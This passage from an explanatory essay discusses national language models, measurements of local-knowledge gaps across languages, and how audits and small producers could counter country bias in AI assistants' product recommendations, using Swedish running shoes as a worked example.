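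Its developers wrote a separate test for that, called SwitzerlandQA. According to *Apertus* (2025), it covers Swiss geography, history, social life, politics and insurance, including the population of individual communes, in German, French, Italian, Romansh and English. This is a better test of whether a national model suits its country, but a model could answer every question correctly without knowing which Swiss firms make running shoes. INCLUDE-2.0 has the same limitation, and its evaluation didn't include SEA-LION or Latam-GPT.

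Continued training has worked better in some languages than in others. In *The Masked Advantage*, Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tested about 80 models on 13 languages and separated skill in a language from access to local knowledge. On general questions, Krikri, a version of Llama adapted to Greek, scored 0.44 lower in Greek than in English, on a scale where each point multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7. On questions about Greece, it scored 0.39 higher in Greek. After allowing for its weaker Greek, asking in Greek therefore gave it an advantage of 0.83 on local knowledge.

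This advantage was 0.32 larger for Krikri than for the average general-purpose model. It was also 0.44 larger for another Greek model and 0.40 larger for a Polish one, but 0.16 smaller for a Persian and an Arabic model. All five still did better on local questions in their own language than in English, so the extra training seems to improve language skills more reliably than it adds local knowledge. The measure compares languages within one model, so it doesn't show that Krikri knows more about Greece than Gemini does.

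Adding more local data may also stop helping after a point. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) tested whether models could recognise American, Dutch and Chinese stereotypes, and found that fine-tuning on local data could improve performance, but only up to a certain amount of data.

Some local facts may need new data, because asking in another language won't bring out a fact that no model has learned. Romanou and colleagues looked for questions about particular places that the 23 models, taken together, answered no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6% of the total and more than 30% in a few countries. Among countries with many questions, Ghana and Nigeria had the highest shares.

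A national model would help its country's producers at home only if people used it, and few will choose a model that answers most questions less well than its competitors. Exporters would gain almost nothing, since German runners have no reason to use a Swedish model. A government that wants to help exporters might do better to publish good local text, such as product tests and trade registers, under licences that let large developers train on it. Developers could ignore it, but if they used it, the information would reach users everywhere.

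### Audits that report each country separately

Small countries can't easily ask for a correction without knowing how large the bias is. Universities, consumer agencies, competition authorities and trade associations could run audits to measure it. National statistics offices could supply sales and import figures as a baseline.

Kerche and colleagues' study is a good template because it varied location and language separately, used search engines as a baseline and reported results for each country. To avoid treating local .com sites as foreign, they checked a site's national domain ending, then its registration record, then where most of its visitors came from. They then classified by hand the 500 most common news sites, which accounted for 84.3% of the news sources.

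Such audits are affordable. Using the internet company Cloudflare to sort all 5,767 sites by type would have cost over $5,000, so Kerche and colleagues used GPT-4o mini, which agreed with Cloudflare on 89% of a sample of 250 sites.

Auditors can test recommenders by simulating users. *Empire Amplifier* (2026) describes an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan that began with field research on rural children who were learning Russian from its videos. The researchers simulated 232 new users from the capital, Bishkek, and 232 from the village of Kochkor, where people have had less exposure to Russian, and recorded the first six videos each was offered. If YouTube followed local language habits, the village should have got mostly Kyrgyz videos. Foreign auditors might not have thought to compare the two places.

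An audit of product recommendations would also need to repeat its runs, test the app that people actually use, and include users abroad. The table uses invented figures to show how Sweden could publish the results for running shoes.

| User's country | Swedish brands' share of sales | Share of places, local-language questions | Share of places, English questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 10% | 7% | 1% |
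| Germany | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In Swedish, the assistant gives Swedish brands 70% of the places their domestic sales would warrant. An audit of Swedish users alone would miss the larger shortfall in Germany, where the figure is 20%. Sales are only one baseline, so the auditor should also publish comparisons with search results and with the choices people make unaided. Audits of music recommendations should use more than one definition of a local artist, since Matrosova and colleagues found that changing the definition can reverse the result.

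Detecting bias in export markets takes much larger samples. In 100 answers with five brands each, an assistant that matched sales in Germany would name Swedish brands two or three times on average, but by chance alone it would name none in about 8% of samples. An auditor would need thousands of answers to tell a fair assistant from a biased one, and would have to count brands that appear in well under 5% of answers. ChoiceEval discarded those brands.

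Researchers in the EU may soon be able to do more than simulate users. According to Kerche and colleagues, ChatGPT's designation as a very large online search engine in August 2026 makes it subject to the Digital Services Act's risk duties and gives vetted researchers the right to request data on those risks.

### What producers can do themselves

A small producer can start by publishing product facts, such as price, size, weight, stock and delivery countries, in a standard format that software can read. It can also upload them as a product feed if the assistant's developer accepts one. In the skincare experiments, better specifications helped an unknown brand only because the model had access to them.

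Good data on the firm's own website may not be enough, because AI search tends to favour what other people have written about a firm. The shoemaker also needs reviews in the magazines, shops and forums that assistants cite, in each country where it wants to sell. Getting such reviews is one of the few remedies that help exporters directly, since a German review can lead an assistant to suggest the shoes to German runners who never mention Sweden.

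The work has a fixed cost, so it is harder on small firms. If translations, sample shoes for reviewers and a good product feed cost €20,000 a year, that is 10% of the shoemaker's yearly profit of €200,000 and 0.03% of its large rival's €60 million. At a margin of €40 a pair, both firms need 500 extra sales to pay for it, an increase of 1.7% for the shoemaker and 0.025% for the rival.

The advantage also shrinks when everyone does the same, as it did when all the invented skincare brands made persuasive claims. If every shoemaker published perfect data, assistants would have to choose by something else, such as the number of reviews or articles, and a firm that can send shoes to a thousand reviewers would regain the advantage.

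Small producers could share the cost of translation and technical work. If 50 Swedish firms jointly paid for one translator, one technical team and one catalogue in ten languages, each would pay a small part of what it would cost alone. They would still need separate reviews and compete with one another for places in assistants' answers. But many of their customers would be abroad, where their main rivals are not Swedish.
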